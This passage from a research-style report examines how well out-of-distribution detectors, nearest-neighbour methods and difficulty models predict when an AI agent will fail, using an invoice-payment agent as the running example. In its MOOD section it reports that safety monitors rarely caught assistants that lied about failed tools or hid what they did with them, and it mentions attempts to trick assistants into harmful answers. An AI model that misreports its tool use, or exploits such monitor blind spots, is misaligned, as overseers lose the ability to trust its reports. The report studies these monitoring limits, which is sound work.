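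The company can set the threshold using only familiar tasks. It scores some that it held back when fitting the detector, then picks the value that flags a chosen share of them, usually 5% or 1%. With 300 invoices held back, a 5% threshold flags the 15 most unusual, and a 1% threshold depends on only three. This procedure controls the rate of false alarms as long as the routine work stays the same, but it doesn't measure what share of unfamiliar tasks get through. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) finds no reasonable way to justify a figure for that share, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar tasks.

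### GEM, a detector for agents that operate screens

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, ran the closest test so far on agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. They trained the model Qwen2-VL-7B on AITZ, a collection of phone tasks covering more than 70 Android app scenarios. They used held-out AITZ steps as the familiar inputs and took the unfamiliar ones from eight other datasets, four for phones, two for desktop computers and two for web browsers. Each input was a screenshot and the user's instruction.

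Of the five older detectors they tried first, the best let through 49% of unfamiliar inputs on phones, 46% on computers and 32% in browsers when the threshold was set to keep 95% of familiar inputs. That detector used embeddings from the model layer that worked best for detection, and finding that layer requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. The two confidence detectors let through 85% to 94% of unfamiliar inputs.

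Wu and colleagues noticed that the AITZ inputs lie in several bands at different distances from their centre, so a single cut-off fits them poorly. GEM models the bands instead. It runs every training input through the agent's encoder to get an embedding, averages the embeddings to find the centre, and calculates each input's straight-line distance from it. Each input is now a single number, d. GEM then fits a *Gaussian mixture*, which is a weighted sum of m bell curves, to these distances:

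p(d) = π₁N(d | μ₁, σ₁²) + … + πₘN(d | μₘ, σₘ²)

Each curve has a centre μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight π, and the weights add up to one. The fitting alternates between two calculations until the fit stops improving. The first finds the probability that each distance belongs to each curve, and the second uses those probabilities to update the weights, centres and standard deviations. GEM uses the number of curves, m, that minimizes −2 log L + m log k, where L is the likelihood of the k training distances under the fitted mixture. The second term discourages extra curves that improve the fit only slightly.

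A new input counts as familiar if its distance lies within n standard deviations of any curve's centre. Otherwise, the agent stops and alerts the user. Suppose the fit finds two curves, centred on distances of 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1, and n is 3. Distances from 7 to 13 and from 17 to 23 are then familiar, so GEM would flag a screen at a distance of 15 and accept one at 21. Because GEM ignores direction, it would also accept a screen at a distance of 21 that differs from the record in an entirely new way.

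GEM separated the datasets with 100% accuracy on five of the eight, and with 99.4% and 96.9% on two more. On the eighth, a set of desktop tasks, its accuracy was 89.5%, below the 91.2% of the best older method. GEM added only 0.05 seconds to a step that took 0.77 seconds.

Wu and colleagues also used GEM to decide which steps to send to GPT-4o, a model running in the cloud. On a mixture of two phone datasets, AITZ and OS-Kairos, the agent alone chose the right action at 49.4% of steps. Sending the steps that GEM flagged to GPT-4o raised this to 58.8%.

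### What GEM separates

GEM's near-perfect scores measure how well it tells AITZ from other datasets. Datasets can differ in screen size, apps and how people phrase instructions, and many of these differences may not affect whether the agent succeeds. In the main test, GEM told AITZ and OS-Kairos apart without an error. If it did the same when used as a gate, it sent GPT-4o every OS-Kairos step and no AITZ step, just as a dataset label would have, regardless of how likely the agent was to fail on each step.

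Wu and colleagues also didn't compare GEM with random escalation, so the 9.4-point gain has no baseline. If GPT-4o got 70% of all steps right, sending it a random 46% of them would also raise accuracy from 49.4% to 58.8%. GEM may well have done better than random escalation, but we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from choosing the right steps and how much from using GPT-4o more often.

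Wu and colleagues also observed that inputs farther from the centre tended to have *higher* success rates. Many distance detectors use distance as a simple measure of risk, though Wu and colleagues do not. A gate that escalated the most distant of these inputs would take away the work the agent did best.

With another model, OS-Atlas, GEM's accuracy on phone data fell to 33%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to OS-Atlas having been trained on most of the phone datasets. GEM was in a sense right to treat those screens as familiar, because they were familiar to the model. But an operator wants to know whether a task is in the *record*. The payment model's training data probably described thousands of refunds, yet the model has never issued one for this company. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026)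 describes the general problem. Modern models are trained in several stages, and an input can be familiar from one stage but unfamiliar to another. Developers often don't disclose the training data, so the operator may not know which inputs are familiar to the model.

### When unfamiliar tasks are rare

Even a fairly good detector produces many false alarms if most tasks are familiar. Suppose 50 of an agent's next 1,000 tasks are unfamiliar, and the company uses a detector as good as the best older one in the browser tests. The detector lets through 95% of the 950 familiar tasks and flags the other 48 or so. It lets through 32% of the 50 unfamiliar tasks and flags the other 34. About 42% of its alarms are therefore correct. If only five of the 1,000 tasks were unfamiliar, about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

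Correctly flagging an unfamiliar task doesn't necessarily prevent a failure either. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of familiar tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and that within each group the detector is no more likely to flag a failure than a success. Without the detector, the agent would fail on about 20 of the 1,000 tasks, roughly ten in each group. The detector is clearly useful, because it escalates about 82 tasks and catches about seven of those failures, while escalating 82 tasks at random would catch fewer than two. But even a perfect detector, which flagged all 50 unfamiliar tasks and nothing else, would miss about half of the failures, because that half occurs on familiar tasks.

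### Unfamiliar and likely to fail

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured this gap on image classifiers. They tested two types of network on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new kinds of object, some showed familiar objects with changes such as blur, and others contained small alterations designed to fool the network. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they simulated a perfect OOD detector and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. It missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests with new kinds of object, and more with the other two kinds of image.

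The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. One network got 93.7% of the original images right and 80.4% after a moderate change in brightness. Rejecting every image with that change would discard about four correct answers for each error prevented. Every rejection was justified only when the images showed new kinds of object, which is true by definition because a classifier with no category for frogs can't label a frog correctly. Agents don't have a fixed list of answers, so they can succeed at tasks they have never done before, and rejecting even a clearly new task may be a false alarm.

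Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge detectors by the errors they catch. Ranking six detectors this way gave a different order from ranking them by how well they recognized unfamiliar images. They also suggest fitting a detector only to cases the model got right. With one simple detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little effect on false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to camera-guided aircraft landing, adopts the same distinction between unfamiliar inputs and inputs the model can't handle.

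Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested whether 27 scores flagged wrong clicks by agents that operate screens, using four openly available models and four datasets. In each of the 16 combinations, the best score computed from the model's internal state had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89, which is high enough to be useful. That score was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the internal state, in 14 combinations and a form of Mahalanobis distance in only two. Kumar and colleagues fitted these scores on a fifth of the same dataset that they used for testing. The results therefore show that a detector can learn to predict errors on familiar kinds of screen, but not how well it would do on a new kind.

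Confidence scores did much better in Kumar and colleagues' tests than in Wu and colleagues' GEM tests. The two confidence detectors in the GEM tests had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 for telling datasets apart. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the best score computed directly from output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87 for flagging wrong clicks. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but it fits Guérin and colleagues' argument that a score can be poor at recognizing unfamiliar inputs and still be reasonable at predicting errors.

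Kumar and colleagues could use only eight of the scores on three commercial models, because those models hide their internal state and output probabilities. The AUROC of the best score ranged from 0.62 to 0.97 depending on the model and dataset. A score's performance on an open model was a poor predictor of its performance on the commercial models.

Detectors built for unfamiliar inputs can sometimes be adapted to look for errors. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) took a score that measures how far a model's internal state is from the point where it would choose a different next token, and averaged it over the answer. On a set of commonsense questions, the averaged score had an AUROC of about 0.69 for picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.63 for perplexity. A gate using it would still miss many errors or escalate many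 correct answers.

### Combining a detector with a judge of safety

Another approach is to use an OOD detector alongside a program that looks for failures directly. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this on conversations with AI assistants. Its benchmark, MOOD, starts from a *guard model*, a classifier that reads a conversation and judges whether it is safe. Existing guard models were trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including attempts to trick the assistant into harmful answers, extreme flattery and lies about the use of tools. They then tested it on those seven.

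The researchers combined the two programs by multiplying the detector's score by a constant and adding the result to the guard model's score. They chose the largest constant that didn't reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so the tuning used no unfamiliar examples. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The results below are for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column covers safe conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili.

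| Monitor | Familiar failures caught | Unfamiliar failures caught, average of seven kinds | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The best combination of a detector and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model matched or beat a guard model 20 times as large working alone. More than half of the unfamiliar failures still went undetected, and the kinds closest to an agent's work were among the hardest to catch. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor caught 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant lied about a missing or failed tool, and 8.5% of those in which it hid what it had done with a tool.

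Perplexity is especially weak here because it averages over the whole conversation, and a lie about a tool may take only a few words. Suppose 490 of the 500 tokens in a payment request each have a probability of one half. If the other ten, which make up a new account number, do too, the perplexity is 2. If those ten each have a probability of only 1%, it rises to about 2.16. Ordinary variation between suppliers could easily hide a difference that small.

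The Swahili result shows the opposite problem. A change of language made the Mahalanobis detector flag almost every harmless conversation as unfamiliar. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to its familiar examples cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many unfamiliar failures as before. The researchers see this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have confirmed that the cases are harmless. That seems right for a language, but it could backfire with refunds. If a clerk approved 20 genuine refunds and added them to the familiar examples, the detector might stop flagging refunds altogether, including forged ones.

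### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Guérin and colleagues assumed a detector that identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on ordinary classifiers can't do this reliably. A distance detector measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence detector measures whether the model is uncertain which familiar label applies, but neither tests whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

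Their simplest experiment used a network trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned features that separate them. Confidence detectors often fail too. Across 14 larger image models, those that kept 95% of familiar images also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They also tend to flag familiar images that are ambiguous, such as a photograph showing several objects.

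An invoice agent could have the same gap. If all its past payments went to accounts already on file, it never had to represent whether an account was new. Two requests that differ only in the account number might then have almost identical embeddings.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Keeping only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the features that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Larger models learned more useful features, but the improvement with size was slow. The researchers also trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognized bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Similarly, a company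 that trained its detector on a few odd requests could expect it to catch requests resembling those examples but possibly miss others.

Some poor results in this field come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a category the model had been trained on. Correcting the mistake raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still treats its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues, because it also measured a gap between detectors that see only familiar data and an ideal detector that has seen both familiar and unfamiliar data.

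### What familiar examples can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data within an agreed range. If that range has no limits, no algorithm can succeed, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. When the same input could be either, the best decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and familiar examples contain no information about that. Garg and colleagues' proof about failure rates relied on a similar ambiguity.

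Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar tasks don't overlap, because the two may lie arbitrarily close together and any finite record leaves gaps between its examples. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere. They also find conditions under which detection can be learned, and think that images with clearly different subjects and styles probably meet those conditions.

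Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks isn't enough, but show that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar task lies more than some known distance τ from all the familiar ones. A detector can then accept a task only if it lies within τ of a recorded task. It will never accept an unfamiliar task, and its false alarms become rarer as the record covers more of the familiar ones. Detection is also learnable if the two groups don't overlap and the frequency of tasks in at least one of them changes smoothly across the space. But if familiar tasks can range without limit, the operator can't use these results to work out in advance how many examples will be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks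 because the data happen to have helpful properties like these.

The refund probably lies far from the invoices, since the request would mention a refund. An invoice in a known supplier's usual template, with only the account number changed, is harder to detect. It carries much the same risk of fraud, but in most embeddings it would lie very close to the record. Any τ small enough to exclude it would probably exclude many genuine invoices too.

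When a company can name a dangerous difference in advance, it can check for it directly instead of inferring it from distance. It can compare the account number with the one on file, escalate any mismatch and test how reliably the check works. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* gives a similar example of a vehicle component intended for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside the intended scope happen abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. It can't detect the other half, which happen within Germany and are out of scope for some other reason.

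## Do distances between task embeddings predict success?

Distances between embeddings could also help estimate success if the agent tends to do equally well on tasks that lie close together. In the *k-nearest-neighbours* (kNN) method, the operator embeds the new task, finds the *k* recorded tasks with the closest embeddings, and uses the agent's success rate on those tasks as its estimated chance of success on the new one. The method needs no training beyond that of the embedding model, and the operator can read the neighbouring tasks to see where an estimate came from.

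### Borrowing outcomes from the nearest tasks

The invoice agent's actual record has no failures, so kNN would predict a 100% chance of success on any task. Suppose the record also included 40 requests to change a supplier's details, ten of which the agent got wrong. To simplify the arithmetic, let each embedding have only two numbers. The first is higher for texts about amounts and purchase orders, and the second for texts about account changes. The refund request mostly repeats the wording of an old invoice, so its embedding is (3, 1). A typical invoice is at (4, 0) and a typical change request is at (1, 3).

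A common measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. This gives 12 / (3.16 × 4) = 0.95 for the refund and the invoice, and 6 / (3.16 × 3.16) = 0.60 for the refund and the change request. If k is 20, the neighbours are all invoices and the estimate is 100%.

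If the number for account changes counted five times as much, the similarities would be 0.51 and 0.89. The 20 neighbours would then be change requests, and the estimate would be about 75%, even though the refund and the record are the same. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers usually train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, and that training includes no information about what makes this agent fail.

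The operator also has to choose k, the number of neighbours. If the true success rate among comparable tasks is 90%, the standard error of the estimate is about 7 percentage points with 20 neighbours and 3 with 100. But a larger k brings in tasks that are less like the new one. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the 2.5% allowed by the earlier gate, the company would need about 120 neighbours without an error, all of them comparable with the new task.

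### Distances between whole datasets

Machine-learning researchers have also measured distances between whole tasks, usually to choose which existing model to reuse for a new task. They represented each task by a collection of labelled examples.

In *Task2Vec*, Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019) computed an embedding for each of 1,460 image-recognition tasks, such as telling species of rodent apart or recognizing denim. They took a network already trained on general photographs, retrained only its last layer on each task, and measured how sensitive its predictions were to each of the other weights. For a small change δw in those weights, the average change in the predictions is roughly proportional to δwᵀFδw, where F is the *Fisher information matrix*. The embedding is the diagonal of F, averaged over each filter, a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern. Tasks that depend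 on the same patterns therefore get similar embeddings.

The distances between species tasks agreed well with biological classification but were less reliable for choosing which model to reuse. On 50 species tasks, choosing the network whose own training task was closest gave an error rate 42.5% higher than the best possible choice, while always using one general-purpose network gave an error rate only 30.2% higher. Some of the closest networks had been trained on tasks too simple to make them very useful for other tasks. When Achille and colleagues adjusted the distance to favour networks trained on complex tasks, the excess error fell to 10.0%. On a more varied set of tasks, even the unadjusted distance led to better choices than always using the general-purpose network, with excess errors of 40.3% and 75.7% respectively.

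Unlike cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions, the adjusted measure is asymmetric. The transfer of reliability is asymmetric too. A good record on difficult refunds would probably be better evidence about routine invoices than a good record on routine invoices would be about difficult refunds.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, compared datasets without training a network on them. Their distance is the lowest average cost of moving the examples in one dataset onto those in the other, where the cost of matching two examples is:

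cost² = (distance between inputs)² + (distance between labels)²

One way to measure the distance between datasets is to represent each label by the group of examples that carry it, which works even when the datasets have no labels in common. This distance correlated well with how hard it was to transfer learning from one dataset to another.

Later papers build on both measures. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses a version of Task2Vec that needs less compute to rank language datasets by how much training on each would help with another task. This ranking was more accurate than ranking the datasets by size. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the transport calculation and compares the resulting distances with transfer performance on images and text.

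These distances predict how useful one task is for *learning* another, which is different from whether an agent will succeed without further training. Suppose an agent should pay every calm payment request and hold every urgent one in one set, and do the reverse in another. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi's distance between the two sets is zero, because the groups of examples are identical and only their names have changed. Swapping the labels doesn't affect a Task2Vec embedding either. Ignoring the swap is reasonable for someone who plans to train a new model, which will learn the new labels, but an agent that kept following the old rule would get every request in the second set wrong. Both measures also require labelled examples of the new task, which the invoice company doesn't have.

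### Familiar kinds of task

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested kNN on single requests in a *router*, a program that reads a task and chooses which model should do it. A router's problem is much like a gate's, since it has to estimate in advance how well each model will do.

They used two collections of prompts with recorded results. RouterBench has 34,771 prompts from seven datasets, with the scores and costs of 11 models on each prompt. SPROUT has 43,887 prompts from six datasets and covers 13 models. The datasets, which Torti and colleagues call families, include school mathematics problems, programming exercises and multiple-choice exams. For each new prompt, the router found the 100 nearest recorded prompts and averaged each model's scores and costs over them. It then chose the model with the highest estimated value of:

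utility = score − λ × cost

The score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much a dollar of cost matters. Torti and colleagues averaged the results over 13 values of λ, starting from zero. A difference of 0.01 in utility equals one more right answer per 100 prompts at the same cost.

When the record included every family, kNN worked well. On average, 95.5% of a prompt's neighbours came from its own family on RouterBench, and 97.3% on SPROUT. Choosing prompts at random would have given about 30%. kNN had a utility of 0.7282 on RouterBench and 0.8187 on SPROUT, compared with 0.6994 and 0.7868 for always using the best single model.

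A lookup table could provide most of this advantage. Always using the model that had done best on the prompt's family and topic gave scores of 0.7229 and 0.8122, which achieved about four-fifths of kNN's gain over the best single model. So the embeddings helped mainly by identifying what kind of task each prompt was.

Embedding distances were less informative about differences between tasks of the same kind. Torti and colleagues measured a prompt's difficulty by the share of models that solved it, then compared prompts from the same family and topic. On RouterBench, a prompt's ten nearest neighbours differed from it in difficulty by an average of 24.6 percentage points, while prompts chosen at random differed by 25.7. On SPROUT, the figures were 18.6 and 24.7. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen: two requests can both be about Python,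 though one asks about a point of syntax and the other about the cause of a timing fault across several interacting functions.

### New kinds of task

The refund is a new kind of task for the invoice agent, so the more relevant test is one where the record has no tasks from the prompt's family. Torti and colleagues removed each family in turn and predicted results on it from the other families. The table gives utility averaged over the 13 values of λ.

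| Method, with the prompt's family removed from the record | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| kNN on text embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| kNN on text embeddings, neighbours with the same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| kNN on a language model's hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

kNN on text embeddings had lost its whole advantage. The neighbours weren't a random mixture, either. On average, a single family supplied 78.4% of them on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. An operator looking at such a list would see what appeared to be a clear match.

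Torti and colleagues then predicted the differences between models from each remaining family separately, to check whether the family that supplied the most neighbours was also the most accurate. It was in only 7 of 91 comparisons on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. Picking a family at random would have found the most accurate one about 15 and 16 times. The comparisons aren't independent, because each family appears once for every value of λ, but they give no sign that the closest family is reliably the most informative.

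The errors in predicting scores matter more for a gate, which has to estimate whether an agent will succeed. Torti and colleagues measured them by mean squared error, where forecasting 50% for every right-or-wrong answer would give 0.25. On new kinds of task, kNN on text embeddings, which borrows outcomes from the nearest neighbours, had an error of 0.206 on RouterBench and 0.207 on SPROUT. This was worse than ignoring the prompt and using each model's overall average, which gave 0.190 and 0.192.

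Perifanis and colleagues got a similar result with 20 smaller models and a different prediction method. On datasets left out of its training, a router using the same text embeddings was right on 67.3% of prompts, compared with 69.2% for the best single model over the whole benchmark. They chose that model using its results on every dataset, including those left out of the router's training, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the router.

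### Using a language model's hidden states

Torti and colleagues got better results by changing the embedding and keeping kNN as it was. They ran each prompt through the first 21 of the 28 layers in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without needing it to write an answer. As the embedding, they used the *hidden state* of the prompt's last token, which is the list of 3,584 numbers the model had computed for that token by layer 21.

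With the prompt's family removed, this raised kNN's utility to 0.7007 on RouterBench and 0.7731 on SPROUT. Results improved on 11 of the 13 families, though one of those gains was within the margin of error. They had chosen the 21st layer partly from earlier results on RouterBench, which could have made the method look better than it is, but kNN also beat its text-embedding version at every other layer they tried, from the 15th to the 28th.

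Hidden states do better partly because they more often match prompts that require the same form of answer. Text embeddings matched multiple-choice prompts with each other, and free-form prompts with each other, 76.4% of the time on RouterBench and 58.9% on SPROUT, compared with 99.9% and 90.2% for hidden states. For example, text embeddings placed school mathematics problems mainly near multiple-choice exam questions, while hidden states placed them near programming exercises and open-ended conversations, which also require a written answer. Utility on the mathematics problems rose from 0.41 to 0.57 with hidden states.

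Torti and colleagues kept the text embeddings but allowed only neighbours with the same answer format. This closed about 92% of the gap between text embeddings and hidden states on RouterBench, and 27% on SPROUT. The restriction also changed which families could supply neighbours, so matching the format may not account for all of the improvement. On SPROUT, hidden states evidently contain other useful information that nobody has yet identified.

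Much of the gain on RouterBench came from better cost estimates, and cost has little to do with whether an agent can be trusted. Replacing only the cost estimates raised utility from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while replacing only the score estimates raised it to 0.6754. On SPROUT, the score estimates accounted for most of the gain.

No router in the study beat the best single model on new families when λ was zero and only right answers counted. That model scored 0.792 on RouterBench and 0.845 on SPROUT, while kNN on hidden states scored 0.785 and 0.824. To do better, a router would have to find prompts that the best model gets wrong and a generally weaker model gets right. Torti and colleagues point out that some of those cases may be luck, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try.

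Gating is easier than routing because it only requires predicting whether one agent will fail. Hidden states helped predict scores, with a mean squared error of 0.178 on RouterBench and 0.161 on SPROUT, 6% and 16% lower than the error from using overall averages. Most of their improvement over text embeddings came from better estimates of how hard a prompt was for all the models together, which are useful for gating even when they don't help a router choose between models. But these gains are modest and were measured on questions with a single answer. An agent's task may involve dozens of steps whose difficulty isn't apparent from the request.

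### Puzzles with the same underlying rule

kNN may fail because prompt embeddings reflect the wording of a prompt too much and the work it requires too little. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, studied embeddings that represent the work more directly. ARC is a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns each input grid into its output, and applies it to a new grid. Their model, VARC, gives each puzzle its own embedding of 512 numbers. For a new puzzle, they adjusted only the embedding, keeping the rest of the model fixed, so that the model reproduced the example pairs as closely as possible.

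These embeddings captured a good deal about the rules. In a simpler set of puzzles with 15 known rules, a linear classifier identified the rule from the embedding every time. For one new ARC puzzle, the nearest training puzzle was an exact duplicate that the collection lists under a different name.

Even so, for most new puzzles, distance to the nearest training puzzle didn't reliably predict whether the model would solve them. Distance was more informative at the extremes. Among the 10% of new puzzles closest to a training puzzle, the model often solved those whose neighbours it had solved and failed those whose neighbours it had failed. It also often failed on very distant puzzles. Deliège and colleagues also tried kNN and several classifiers and found no strong signal. They suspect that many new puzzles follow rules unlike any in training, but they can't confirm this because ARC's puzzles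 come without stated rules. VARC is also a small model, with about 18 million weights, so the pattern may not hold for the much larger models that run most agents.

A further experiment suggests that success depends on which tasks training covered, as well as how close they are to the new one. Deliège and colleagues made 121 puzzles whose rules move a single coloured cell up to five squares left or right and up to five squares up or down. They trained VARC on some of the moves and tested it on the rest, again adjusting only the embedding. It usually solved a new move if training had included at least two moves with the same horizontal part and at least two with the same vertical part. But when training covered every purely horizontal and purely vertical move and no diagonal ones, it couldn't combine them into diagonal moves. A model that had learned to move a cell one square and three squares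 to the right couldn't move it four, just one square further.

Success depended on whether training had covered both the parts of a task and some examples of combining them. The invoice agent could have the same difficulty. Suppose it has a good record of paying invoices and, separately, of checking suppliers' bank details. The refund would lie close to both sets of tasks, but the agent would never have made a payment that depended on the result of a check.

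### What a small or large distance justifies

If a new task is of a kind that the record already covers, a small distance justifies using the neighbours' outcomes as a first estimate. It doesn't justify letting the agent act alone without other checks, because a changed environment can make the agent fail even when the instructions stay the same, as happened in Singh and colleagues' command-line tasks. If the task is of a new kind, Torti and colleagues' results suggest giving a small distance between texts almost no weight.

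A large distance is a good reason to set the record aside and escalate a high-stakes task, but it doesn't predict that the agent will fail. Deliège and colleagues' most distant puzzles often ended in failure, but the pattern in the GEM experiments was the reverse.

An operator with records of several kinds of work can test whether distance helps predict a particular agent's success. The operator hides one kind of task at a time, predicts its outcomes from the nearest tasks of other kinds, and compares the errors with those from using the agent's overall success rate. If the nearest-task predictions aren't more accurate, the operator has no reason to rely on them for the next new kind of task. The invoice company can't run this test because its record covers only one kind of task.

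## Can features of a task predict failure better than resemblance does?

Nearest-neighbour prediction did poorly on new kinds of task, partly because two tasks can use similar words but differ greatly in difficulty. An operator could try to measure difficulty directly instead. If the new task's difficulty and the agent's ability are measured on matching scales, the record doesn't need to contain similar tasks.

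### Ability minus difficulty

*Item response theory* (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who answered different questions. In its simplest version, each test-taker has one ability, θ, and each question has one difficulty, β. The chance of success is the logistic function of the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of success. Suppose the payment agent has an ability of 2, a routine invoice has a difficulty of −2.6 and the refund has a difficulty of 1. The differences are 4.6 and 1, so the agent succeeds on 99% of such invoices and 73% of such refunds. To keep the failure rate below the 2.5% that the earlier gate allowed, ability has to exceed difficulty by about 3.7. For the $40,000 refund, where the failure rate is limited to 1 in 8,000, ability has to exceed difficulty by about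 9.

Researchers estimate both sets of numbers from a table showing which agents solved which tasks. The invoice record is a poor basis for this. Because it contains no failures, a higher ability always fits it better, so the best-fitting ability is infinite unless the operator assumes some limit in advance. Easy tasks also provide little information about ability. In this model, a task's information is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time, so 300 invoices of the second kind provide about as much information as 12 tasks of the first.

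Standard IRT estimates a task's difficulty only from agents' attempts at it, so it can't place a new task on the scale. A gate needs that estimate before any agent attempts the task.

### Estimating the difficulty of a coding task

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated a task's difficulty from its features, using public results from four coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents change real software projects, often to fix a reported bug. In GSO they make programs run faster, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 they work on the command line.

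They first fitted ordinary IRT to the results, then trained a linear formula to predict each task's difficulty from a list of numbers describing the task. In one version, the list was an embedding of the task and its reference solution. In the other, it was 15 ratings, mostly by Claude Opus 4.6, of things such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how easily someone could check the result.

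For new tasks within SWE-bench Verified, the two lists together gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for each agent's average success rate. That average is the same for every task, so it would score exactly 0.5 for a single agent. It reaches 0.72 here because the comparison pools many agents, and successes are more likely than failures to come from strong agents. Part of the 0.84 therefore reflects differences between agents, which don't help a company decide what its one agent may do.

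Many of the best features would also be missing when a gate has to decide. The reference solution shows how much code has to change, and the tests show what the result must satisfy, but a company with a finished solution wouldn't need the agent. Ge and colleagues measured what each source adds, using the ratings without the embeddings:

| Information behind the prediction | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
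|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Task description only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Description and state of the project | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Description, project and tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| All of these and the solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| IRT fitted to the outcomes themselves | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

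A gate could usually use the information in the first three rows, since a program can inspect the project before the agent starts. On GSO, using that information gives no gain over the agent's average. How hard it is to speed up a program apparently depends on things the request doesn't mention. Embeddings of the description alone did slightly worse than the ratings on three of the four benchmarks, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.78.

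The refund is closer to Ge and colleagues' harder test, in which they left out one benchmark and predicted its results from the other three. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro, depending on the features, and 0.72 to 0.74 on GSO. The baselines, which used the average success rate of the agent's underlying model, scored 0.57 and 0.64. An IRT model that had seen the answers scored 0.91 on both. Ge and colleagues' predictions still used the reference solutions, and all four benchmarks cover computing tasks, so the step from invoices to refunds could be larger. They call the estimates a coarse first guess for benchmark designers, who can correct them as results come in.

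### When the agent changes

Ge and colleagues also split ability into two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold, and added them together:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β))

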